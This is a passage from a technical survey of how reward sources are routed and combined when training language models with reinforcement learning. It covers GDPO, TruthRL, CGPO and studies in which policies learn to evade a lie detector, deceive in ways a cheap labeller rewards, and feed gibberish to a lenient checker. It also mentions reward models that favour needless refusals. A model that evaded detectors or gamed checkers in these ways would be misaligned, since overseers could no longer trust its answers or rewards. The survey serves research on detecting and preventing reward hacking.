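so the safety source must also score $y'$ above $y$. The same argument works if $y$ goes to the helpfulness source. The policy can gain only by raising the score that was lower to begin with. There is no boundary jump either, since the two scores are equal where the branches meet, and the reward never changes by more than the larger of the changes in the two scores.

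This guarantee still allows the caught recipe to beat the refusal, because the refusal's lower score is helpfulness and the recipe scores higher on it. The policy gets no credit for improving the higher score, so making a fairly safe but unhelpful answer safer doesn't raise its reward. The two scales also have to match. If every safety score rose by 5, helpfulness would always be the lower score and safety would never count. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they took the minimum over an ensemble of reward models.

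**The product** of the two scores has no branches, so there is no boundary to cross. OpenAI used a reward of this kind in its safe-completion training. Unlike the minimum, the product lets a gain in one score make up for a loss in the other. An answer that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. If its helpfulness rises to 0.9 and its safety falls to 0.3, the product rises to 0.27, while the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Doubling one source's scores doubles every reward and doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant to them changes the trade-off. The rule fails with negative scores, because an answer that scores −2 on both would get +4.

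**The veto** often creates a big jump in reward at its boundary, but the jump always favours passing the check as long as the floor is below anything a passing answer can earn. Many reward models give negative scores, and with one of those, a floor of 0 would reward the policy for failing the check whenever its passing answers scored below zero. A veto also doesn't distinguish between failures, so if every answer in a GRPO group fails, they all earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Once an answer passes, making it safer earns no more reward, as under Llama 2's rule.

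### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

The conditional bonus is common when one goal is much easier to reach than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first.

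The trade-off is the same as with AdaptThink's bonus for skipping the reasoning. If a short attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$ and a long one with probability $q$, and a length reward of weight $w$ is simply added on, long reasoning pays only if

$$q - p > w.$$

At $w = 1$ that can't happen. At $w = 0.5$, the extra reasoning has to add more than 50 percentage points to the chance of success, which few problems allow. If the policy gets the length reward only for correct answers, the short attempt earns $p(1+w)$, and long reasoning pays when

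$$q > (1+w)\,p.$$

On a hard problem with $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, the simple sum gives 1.2 for the short attempt and 0.5 for the long one. Adding the condition changes these to 0.4 and 0.5, so the policy does better by thinking longer. On an easy problem with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.9$, the short attempt still scores higher, as it should.

The experiments fit this reasonably well. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the unconditional length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Making the length reward depend on correctness had a much larger effect. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy also averaged over five mathematics tests.

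| Length reward goes to | Algorithm | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME answers over the limit (%) | Average accuracy, five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 |
| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 |
| Correct short answers only | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 |

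The paper's own algorithm, GDPO, standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, whereas GRPO standardises the sum. In a group of two, GRPO gives an answer the same advantage whether it beats the other on one reward or on both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it wins on both.

With GRPO, the condition helped on AIME but made no difference to the five-test average. With GDPO, it raised that average by about 1.4 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so each gain of three to five points amounts to about one problem. The condition clearly changes how the policy uses its tokens, but the evidence that it makes the policy more accurate is weaker.

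The condition also increases how much the policy gains from errors in the correctness check. A short wrong answer receives $1 + w$ if the checker accepts it and nothing if the checker rejects it. With the simple sum, acceptance raised the reward by only 1.

In their coding experiments, Liu and colleagues left one easy reward unconditional. A program earned it by running without errors, whether or not it passed any tests, so a program that does nothing would qualify. There is no clear sign that the policy learned to write such programs. Averaged over four test sets, the reward cut the share of faulty programs by nearly seven percentage points with either algorithm. The pass rate rose by one point with GRPO and fell by 1.4 points with GDPO.

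A threshold on a partial score is riskier than one on plain correctness. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to choose which other language models to consult on a question. These models help with the answer and are not reward sources. The main reward is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the correct one. Rewards for format, economical use of the other models and two further aims apply only if F1 exceeds a threshold.

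F1 gives partial credit for hedging. If the correct answer is "Paris", then "Paris or Lyon" scores 0.5. Suppose a response that reaches the threshold of 0.4 earns extra rewards of 0.6 on top of its F1 score. If the policy assigns the two cities equal probability, naming one earns 1.6 half the time, or 0.8 on average, while naming both earns 1.1 every time. Without the extra rewards, both strategies would average 0.5, so the jump in reward at the threshold makes hedging the better strategy. A threshold above 0.5 would remove the incentive to hedge in this example.

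Yu and colleagues report that ReCal's answers matched exactly on 48.1% of questions, averaged over seven test sets, compared with 41.4% for Router-R1, an earlier system. Exact match gives no credit for an answer like "Paris or Lyon", so widespread hedging would have lowered ReCal's score. But the gain can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because ReCal also changed how training standardises and weights its rewards.

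### When crossing the boundary is the aim

Some rewards exist to make the policy change branch. A model that doesn't know an answer should admit it, and a developer can encourage this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value $a$ for abstaining. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average. It should therefore answer when

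$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

With $a = 0$, that means answering only above 50% confidence.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. They then trained it with different rewards for abstaining:

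| Reward for abstaining | Should answer above | Abstained (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% confidence | 0.2 | 60.3 | 39.5 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4 | 57.7 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0 | 56.6 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7 | 50.5 | 15.8 |

Abstentions rise steadily with the reward for abstaining, as the formula predicts. The differences between rows also allow a rough check of the thresholds. When the reward rises from 0 to 0.5, the model abstains on 9.7 more questions in every hundred. Correct answers fall by 6.1 and wrong ones by 3.6, so the model would have got 63% of those questions right, which is within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. The same calculation gives 17% for the step from −1 to −0.5, also within its range, and 13% for the step from −0.5 to 0, which is below its range of 25% to 50%. These are separate training runs, so the agreement can only be approximate.

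GRPO reaches the 50% rule without eliciting a confidence estimate from the model, because the policy's own attempts at the question serve as an estimate of its chance of being right. With $a = 0$, an abstention earns 0, and the group baseline is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. The abstention is therefore above the baseline exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

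Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. That conclusion depends on their measure, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones and so also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A hospital and a quiz app could reasonably choose different values of $a$.

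Wei and colleagues also tried fixing the reward for abstaining on each question before training. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was correct they labelled the question as beyond the model's knowledge. On those questions abstaining earned +1 and anything else −1. This label depends only on the prompt. Adding it to the reward with $a = 0$ lowered the truthfulness measure from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that a fixed label becomes outdated as the model learns during training, whereas the GRPO baseline updates with every group.

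The errors of the check matter here too. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged correctness with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. They don't report how often the checker rejected correct answers, but the arithmetic suggests an explanation. If the checker accepts a correct answer with probability $c$ and never accepts a wrong one, answering pays only when

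$$p > \frac{1}{2c}.$$

If the checker rejects more than half of all correct answers, perhaps because they are worded differently from the reference answer, the right-hand side is above 1, and the policy earns the most reward by abstaining even when it is certain. A lenient checker lowers the threshold, for example from 50% to 37.5% if it accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones.

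In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues tried to encourage better reasoning by multiplying the outcome reward, which is negative for wrong answers, by one plus a score for reasoning quality. Good reasoning then raises the reward for a correct answer but lowers it for a wrong one, from −1 towards −2. Reasoning quality ended at 54.7, below the 56.6 of the model trained on outcomes alone. Adding the reasoning score instead of multiplying by it raised reasoning quality to 59.1 but lowered truthfulness by about one point. A third version applied the reasoning score as a multiplier only to correct answers, and did worse than outcomes alone on both measures. The differences are small, but none of the three versions improved truthfulness over the outcome reward alone.

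### Routing on the prompt with a veto on the response

A developer can choose the reward model based on the prompt and use the response only to decide whether to give the reward. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta built a training method on this idea, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), in *The Perfect Blend* (2024).

CGPO first sorts prompts into classes such as general chat, mathematics and code, and harmful intent. Each class has its own training settings and its own set of judges, which are either programs, such as one that runs code, or language models that check for a specific fault. Several classes can share a reward model. In the experiments, one helpfulness model covered general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. The judges target the reward model's known weaknesses on each class. For example, the reward model may give high scores to wrong solutions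 in mathematics, so a judge checks the final answer. It may also favor refusals of harmless requests in general chat, so a judge checks for those.

If $k(x)$ is the class of the prompt, the reward in the policy-gradient version of CGPO is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r_{k(x)}(x,y) - r_{k(x)}(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge for } k(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

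Here $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt, taken from existing data or from the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer as good as the baseline gets a reward of 0.5.

This design avoids several of the faults above. One reward model scores both $y$ and $\bar y$, so any constant offset in its scores cancels. Every passing answer receives a reward above 0, so failing a judge is never an advantage. And the policy can't change its wording to get a reward model that gives higher scores, because the prompt has already determined which one applies.

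CGPO also limits optimisation pressure by class. It shrinks an answer's reward as the answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model, and cuts the reward to zero at a set limit. The limit is tight for general chat, where the judges are imprecise, and looser for mathematics, code and instruction following, where they are precise. The table of recall against $\beta$ supports this choice, because a check that misses many cases is tolerable only if the model stays close to the reference model during training.

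Dangerous answers that the judge misses remain a problem. One version of CGPO generates several answers per prompt, discards those that fail a judge or drift too far, and trains on the highest-scoring answer left. In the earlier example, missed dangerous answers make up 4.5% of the reference model's output. If they outscore everything else and CGPO generates eight answers per prompt, it would train on a dangerous answer for 31% of such prompts, because that is how often at least one missed answer appears among the eight.

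Misclassifying a prompt also sends the response to the wrong judges. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues describe judges for general chat that check for needless refusals and factual errors. If the household-chemicals question were classified as general chat, an accurate recipe for toxic gas would pass both checks.

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues compared CGPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With PPO, scores on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, fell sharply partway through training, which they interpret as severe reward hacking. With CGPO, the scores kept rising. They report that CGPO ended up ahead of PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard and 5% on HumanEval.

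The coding result is good evidence that a veto can stop one kind of reward hacking. But a judge can check code by running it, while judges for safety or factual accuracy have to rely on another language model's assessment, so the coding result is little evidence about how well they would work. The overall gains reflect the calibrated rewards and the separate settings for each class as well as the judges.

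Two later papers discuss CGPO, but neither independently tests whether its judges prevent reward hacking. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes CGPO's constrained objective as background for work on models that correct their own reasoning. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) repeats the gains reported in the original paper and adds that running several reward models and judges takes a lot of computation.

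## What have training experiments with response-dependent routing shown?

The closest direct test is Cundy and Gleave's study of Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). A costly labeller who prefers the truth judges the responses that the detector flags, and a cheap labeller who prefers undetected lies judges the rest. The experiments test whether policies trained on these labels become honest or learn to evade the detector.

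### A lie detector as the router

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, a user question that relates to at least one of them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

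The detector is a simple classifier applied to the original Llama model's internal activations as that model processes the response. It uses the original model throughout, so the policy can influence the detector only through the text it writes. Moving the decision threshold changes the true positive rate, the share of lies that the detector flags. Catching more than 99% of lies means also flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

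No people labelled the pairs. Cundy and Gleave used the rewards given earlier (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie) and drew each preference at random with probability

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave say a detected lie does so 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%, as does a follow-up study by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The formula would give 5% for a reward gap of 3, which is the gap between an undetected lie and a detected one.

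The labels reach the policy in several steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave train the detector on 5% of the examples, using the true labels.
2. The detector and the simulated labellers mark a preferred answer in each remaining pair.
3. The model trains on the preferred answers for one pass, which produces the reference model.
4. A reward model learns from the pairs to score single answers.
5. GRPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores, with eight answers per prompt and a default $\beta$ of 0.1.

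DPO skips the last two steps and learns directly from the labelled pairs. SOLiD is an indirect case of response-dependent routing because the detector isn't used after the second step. A single reward model scores everything the policy writes, but it was trained on labels that depended on the detector.

### What the policies learned

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive. The third column below, derived from the labelling formula, gives the share of training pairs in which the label should favour the lie.

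| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Labels favouring the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

If the policy lied without adapting to the detector, a lie would earn $2 - 3t$ on average, where $t$ is the detector's true positive rate. This is less than the reward for truth when $t$ exceeds one third. At a true positive rate of 57%, such a lie would earn 0.29 on average, yet the first policy lied almost every time. Nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, so it had learned to write the kinds of lie that go to the cheap labeller. This is steering as defined earlier, and it made the policy much more deceptive than the labels were on average.

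The three rates come from samples of 100 prompts, but runs at other thresholds show the same pattern. GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of answers once the true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. DPO policies lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse.

### Exploration, detector accuracy and the KL penalty

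With GRPO, the policy can keep trying variations on any lie that the reward model scores highly. DPO uses a single fixed pair of responses per prompt, which makes it hard to learn which features help a lie evade the detector. The DPO policies learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies, but not how to tailor a lie. The DPO policy in the table lied slightly less often than the original Llama model, which lied in 22% of its answers.

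It is not obvious why detector accuracy matters, because an undetected lie earns a reward of 2 whether the true positive rate is 57% or 95%. By the branch-odds formula, a policy trained directly on the intended rewards at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore end up lying almost every time at either rate, even if undetected lies were rare at the start.

The reward model doesn't reproduce those rewards perfectly, and a better detector leaves it fewer undetected lies to learn from. With 60,000 pairs, a detector with a true positive rate of 57% misses about 26,000 lies, while one with a rate of 95% misses only 3,000. Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a second reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences. It correctly identified about 70% of undetected lies when the true positive rate was around 60%, but only 35% when it was 88%. With this stronger reward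 model, policies became honest only at a higher true positive rate. The honest GRPO policies were therefore honest partly because their reward model hadn't learned the cheap labeller's preferences, and a larger dataset could remove that protection.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's recognition of undetected lies fully explains the results. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, recognition rose only from 35% to 55%, while the share of deceptive answers jumped from about 25% to 90%. But such a jump is plausible when $\beta$ is 0.1, because a modest change in the reward model's scores can then change the policy greatly. If the reference model is equally likely to lie or tell the truth, the optimal policy lies 12% of the time when undetected lies score 0.2 below the truth, and 88% of the time when they score 0.2 above it.

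The KL penalty made the most difference with a mediocre detector. At a true positive rate of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased, while at $\beta$ below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a true positive rate of about 90%, $\beta$ had much less effect, and with DPO it had no clear effect. Every answer followed the same template at $\beta = 0.001$, but answers were varied and fluent at 0.1, so evasion at the stronger penalty would be much harder to spot by reading a few samples.

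### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO part of the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a close variant of GRPO. With a fixed penalty $\beta$, models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15.

At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. These figures include only lies that a detector with a fixed threshold misses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8% and 93% above. The downward trend is clear for Llama at true positive rates of 80% or more, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, and for Qwen at 90% or more.

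The trend might seem surprising, because a larger reward model should be better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this preference as the probability that the reward model scores an undetected lie above an honest answer. This probability fell as detectors improved, and policies lied less when it was lower. This supports the explanation that better detectors reduce the reward model's preference for undetected lies, which in turn reduces lying by the policy, although the evidence is correlational. Larger reward models were more likely to score undetected lies above honest answers when the detector's true positive rate was 80% or lower, but at higher rates size made no significant difference.

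The larger models also started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers around 80% of the time, partly because they made up details, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In a regression, the reference model's deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted the final policy's deception about equally well in most experiments. Much of the improvement with size may therefore come from a better starting point that the KL limit preserved, so it doesn't show that larger models are less able to exploit a detector.

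The KL limit itself restricts how far any branch's share can move. If the reference model writes a certain kind of response with probability $q$ and the policy writes it with probability $p$, then a divergence of 0.15 requires

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \ \le\ 0.15.$$

If 0.15 measures the divergence over a whole response, as the formula from Hollinsworth and colleagues implies, a behaviour that starts at 1% of responses can reach about 10% at most. One that starts at 5% can reach about 21%, and one that starts at 47% can reach about 74%. For one 8-billion-parameter run with a true positive rate of 70%, they report deception in 47% of the reference model's answers and 74% of the policy's, so the policy may have reached the limit. If 0.15 is instead an average per token, the limit is much looser and the match is a coincidence.

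In the same run, the reference model had already learned from the router's labels before reinforcement learning began. The original model was deceptive in 30% of its answers, and training on the preferred answers raised this to 47%. The KL penalty then kept the policy close to this more deceptive model.

### When the detector flags the truth

The costly labeller is the main expense in SOLiD. Cundy and Gleave also tried a variant, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without review, even if the answer is true. With 60,000 pairs, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 costly reviews.

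The two versions differ only in how they treat truthful answers that the detector flags by mistake. Under SOLiD-Defer, such an answer loses to a flagged lie half the time and to an undetected lie 95% of the time. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the standard version at moderate accuracy, but deception increased again when the true positive rate passed 90% and false positives became common.

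Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see that increase. In their runs, both versions ended with roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception at true positive rates of 90% or more. SOLiD-Defer did no worse than the standard version, even with a detector from another dataset that wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers. They suggest that plainly honest answers may still have received higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this.

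False positives are a practical problem for the standard version because each one requires a review. When the detector and the policy learned from the same kind of data, models above one billion parameters had false positive rates below 3% at a true positive rate of 90%. With a detector trained on MASK, a different honesty dataset, the rate for Qwen models exceeded 30%. A detector trained on other models' answers also did badly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, flagging more than half of the truthful ones at high true positive rates. If one response in a hundred were a lie, about 4% of responses would go to the costly labeller at a 3% false positive rate, and about half would at a 50% rate.

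The detector also missed most uninstructed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues generated some deceptive answers by instructing the model to deceive and collected others that arose without instruction. At the working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Many of these lies were subtle, misleading by omission or euphemism, and a few revealed almost as much as the truthful answer did. Even so, a true positive rate of 99% on instructed lies may not predict how many of a deployed model's lies the detector would catch. If it caught fewer than a third, lying would earn more reward on average than honesty under SOLiD, even if the model never learned to evade the detector.

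### How far the SOLiD results carry

The simulated labellers follow a fixed formula, and the cheap one always favours undetected lies. Real labellers vary, and would often notice a lie or dislike it for other reasons. Every comparison pairs one truth with one lie, so the reward model never has to weigh honesty against usefulness, as it would with ordinary preference data. SOLiD also chooses a labeller separately for each answer and then compares the two scores, whereas in practice one person usually judges both answers.

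The KL limit of 0.15 is twice the 0.075 that Hollinsworth and colleagues cite from a recent open training run, but they acknowledge that aggressive training could exceed it. Neither study tested reasoning models or put the detector directly into the reward during reinforcement learning.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found a similar pattern with reward hacking instead of lies. A monitor could detect some forms of hacking but not others. Penalising the flagged responses, or removing them from training, nearly eliminated the detectable forms but left high rates of the undetectable ones. The paper's method, GRAFT, concentrates the hacking behaviour in an added set of parameters that developers delete after training. Before the deletion, the model hacked in both detectable and undetectable ways and did not learn to avoid the monitor. This supports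 the view that models learn evasion because training rewards the two kinds of hacking differently.

### Checkers that pass on what they can't match

Mathematical training is a second setting, with real tasks and no simulated labellers. A rule-based checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject a correct one written differently from the reference answer, such as 45° instead of $\pi/4$. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more as the model being checked got stronger.

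Their remedy is a cascade, in which a language model gives a second opinion on every answer that the rules reject:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the rules accept } y,\\ M(x,y) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the language model's verdict, either 0 or 1. The response determines which checker has the last word. Because both verdicts are binary, the cascade is the same as taking the maximum of the two. Unlike the minimum discussed earlier, the maximum passes on every wrong acceptance by either checker.

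Each wrong answer gets a second chance at a reward of 1, so the policy can reach the weaker checker just by answering incorrectly. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the weaker checker accepts a trick with probability $a$, the trick has the higher expected reward roughly when $a > q$. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on hard problems, where $q$ is low.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty. A cascade with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned the second checker to judge answers better, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rules had rejected.

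The better checker produced a worse policy. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, which judged a separate sample of responses at each checkpoint, gave the policy lower and lower marks. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted as correct. The same thing happened on two other training sets:

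| Training data | Test | Rules only (%) | Rules and another model (%) | Rules and the fine-tuned checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Six mathematics tests | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Six mathematics tests | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The "other model" is the ordinary model in the first row and a separate checker called general-verifier in the other two. The mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how far the policy's score fell afterwards. On the science test, the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker scored slightly below the 36.4% it scored before training.

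Testing the checkers beforehand would have given only a partial warning. Huang and colleagues tested each one on 13 kinds of trick answer. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of the answers made of meaningless symbols and 10.6% of the gibberish. The ordinary model accepted 23.6% and 20.8%, yet no policy exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't capable enough to find the weakness. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

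A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did much better. One such model, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of the trick answers in the main categories. When it served as the second checker in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the trained model's accuracy on AIME was still at its highest at the end of the run. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a trick answer more chances to mislead the checker.

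These results show that a cascade can help, and that its weakest checker can ruin a training run. They don't isolate the effect of routing, because the fine-tuned checker would presumably have accepted gibberish even if it had judged every answer alone. The rules gave no protection because they can overrule the second checker only by accepting an answer that it would reject.

Later work has found similar benefits and risks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared training with rules and with model-based checkers, and concluded that a strong model matters most when answers are hard to verify. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines the rules with continuous scores from a reward model, which gives the policy more information than a 0 or 1. *Gaia2* (2026) trained agents with a checker that included a language-model judge, and an agent learned to overwhelm the judge with increasingly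 complex text. Adding a style check stopped this behavior.

### Has anyone varied only the router's input?

The cleanest experiment would train two policies with the same reward sources, data and KL penalty, and change only whether the router reads the response. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, though one could be in the appendix of a paper on another subject.

Two ablations come close to isolating the effect of the router's input. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) breaks some mathematics problems into smaller steps that each earn a reward. It compares choosing these problems by fixed difficulty labels with choosing them by the policy's current performance, and reports that the full gain requires the latter. But fixed labels also become outdated as the policy improves, so the comparison changes more than the router's input.

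*PathRouter* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching a graph of facts. Its router sorts each attempt by whether the answer is correct and whether the model found the right evidence. Routing on only one of these criteria lowered the scores for both answers and evidence. This comparison shows that a router can benefit from using more of the response, but it doesn't test routing without the response, because all three versions of the router use it.

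### What to measure during training

The simplest measurement is the share of responses in each branch over time. In one training run, *CLARity* (2025) found that one type of response became much more common while reasoning grew shorter and more superficial, and it treats the increase as evidence of reward hacking.

Branch shares are more informative when combined with the average reward in each branch. Let $p_k$ be the share of responses in branch $k$ and $m_k$ their average reward. The change in overall reward between two checkpoints then splits exactly into two parts:

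$$\Delta R = \sum_k \tilde m_k\,\Delta p_k + \sum_k \tilde p_k\,\Delta m_k,$$

where a tilde means the average of the two checkpoints. The first sum comes from moving between branches and the second from changes within them. Suppose branch $A$ grows from 10% to 60% of responses, while its average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.72 and that of branch $B$ from 0.40 to 0.42. Overall reward climbs from 0.43 to 0.60. Of that gain of 0.17, the move to $A$ accounts for 0.15.

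In SOLiD, the branch shares alone would be misleading, because an honest policy and one that has learned to evade the detector both trigger it less often and send most of their answers to the cheap labeller. Telling the two policies apart requires a judge that isn't used in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of held-out monitoring, and Huang and colleagues' checks with GPT-4o are a practical example.

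The judge's agreement with the reward should be tracked separately in each branch. Suppose the judge agrees with 98% of the verdicts from one source and 50% of those from another. If the second source handles 10% of responses, overall agreement is 93%, which looks high. If its share grows to 40%, overall agreement drops to 79%, although agreement for each source is unchanged. Small branches should also be sampled separately. A random sample of 1,000 responses contains about 20 from a branch with a 2% share, which is too few to estimate agreement to within several percentage points.

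The router's scores can provide an earlier warning. In Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive policy, the lies stayed below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A cluster of responses just on the higher-reward side of a threshold is therefore worth investigating. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but would also have raised more false alarms.

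Branch labels can also become inaccurate. Gan and colleagues found disguised reasoning in responses that were labeled as direct answers, so the share of responses in each branch would, on its own, have suggested that the policy had stopped reasoning. They looked at features that the router ignored, such as length and words typical of second thoughts.

The held-out judge needs checking too, ideally on responses from the trained policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the same 200 answers from one policy under two versions of its instructions. It rated 57.5% of them deceptive under the older version and 74% under the newer one. A person reviewed the 33 disagreements and agreed with the newer version's rating in 28. The policy had moved towards omissions and evasive phrasing, which GPT-4o often missed under the older instructions. On the original model's answers, the two versions'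 rates differed by only 6.5 percentage points.

When correct answers are known, a developer can avoid relying on a judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses an artificial task in which a faulty checker looks at only part of the answer, so correct responses and hacks earn the same reward and only a separate test of the full answer can tell them apart. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker with generated inputs before training and reporting how often it accepts wrong answers. For open-ended tasks, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and studies how they lead to reward hacking. Developers could test a monitoring system similarly by adding a known offset to one branch and checking whether the monitor detects the policy moving towards that branch.

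## How does prompt-only routing fail under optimisation pressure?

Prompt-only routing stops the policy from raising its reward by steering its answers towards a higher-scoring source, but the reward can still be wrong. A router may send a prompt to an unsuitable source, and even a suitable source misses faults it wasn't built to detect. The policy can also learn to behave well only on prompts that look a certain way. Longer training and a weaker KL penalty tend to make these problems worse because they let the policy fit the reward's errors more closely.

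### How recent recipes assign rewards

DeepSeek and NVIDIA both assign rewards mainly by type of task in their recent models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it used a generative reward model (a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it) together with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer).

DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains, each with its own prompts and rewards, and then merged more than ten of them into one. During the merger, the final model writes responses, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This merger replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The final model has no reward to exploit while it learns from the specialists, but it can pick up anything they learned by exploiting their own rewards.

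DeepSeek uses the policy as its own generative reward model and trains it to judge and answer at the same time. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust. But because the reward model shares the policy's weights, every update changes both, so training can alter how the policy's future responses are scored even though the prompt determines which reward source applies.

The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) are trained on several environments in a single run, where an environment is a set of tasks with its own way of computing the reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) splits reinforcement learning into three stages. The first uses a mixture of checkable tasks, which helps prevent gains on one task from causing losses on another. Software engineering tasks have their own stage because they take much longer to run. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which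 uses a reward model trained on human preferences. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model on both preferences and synthetic safety data, so the same reward model can score helpfulness and safety.

Rubrics take prompt-only routing down to the individual prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as

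$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where the prompt $x$ determines the criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and $s$ scores the response on each one with weight $w_k$. The response affects the scores but not the list of criteria.

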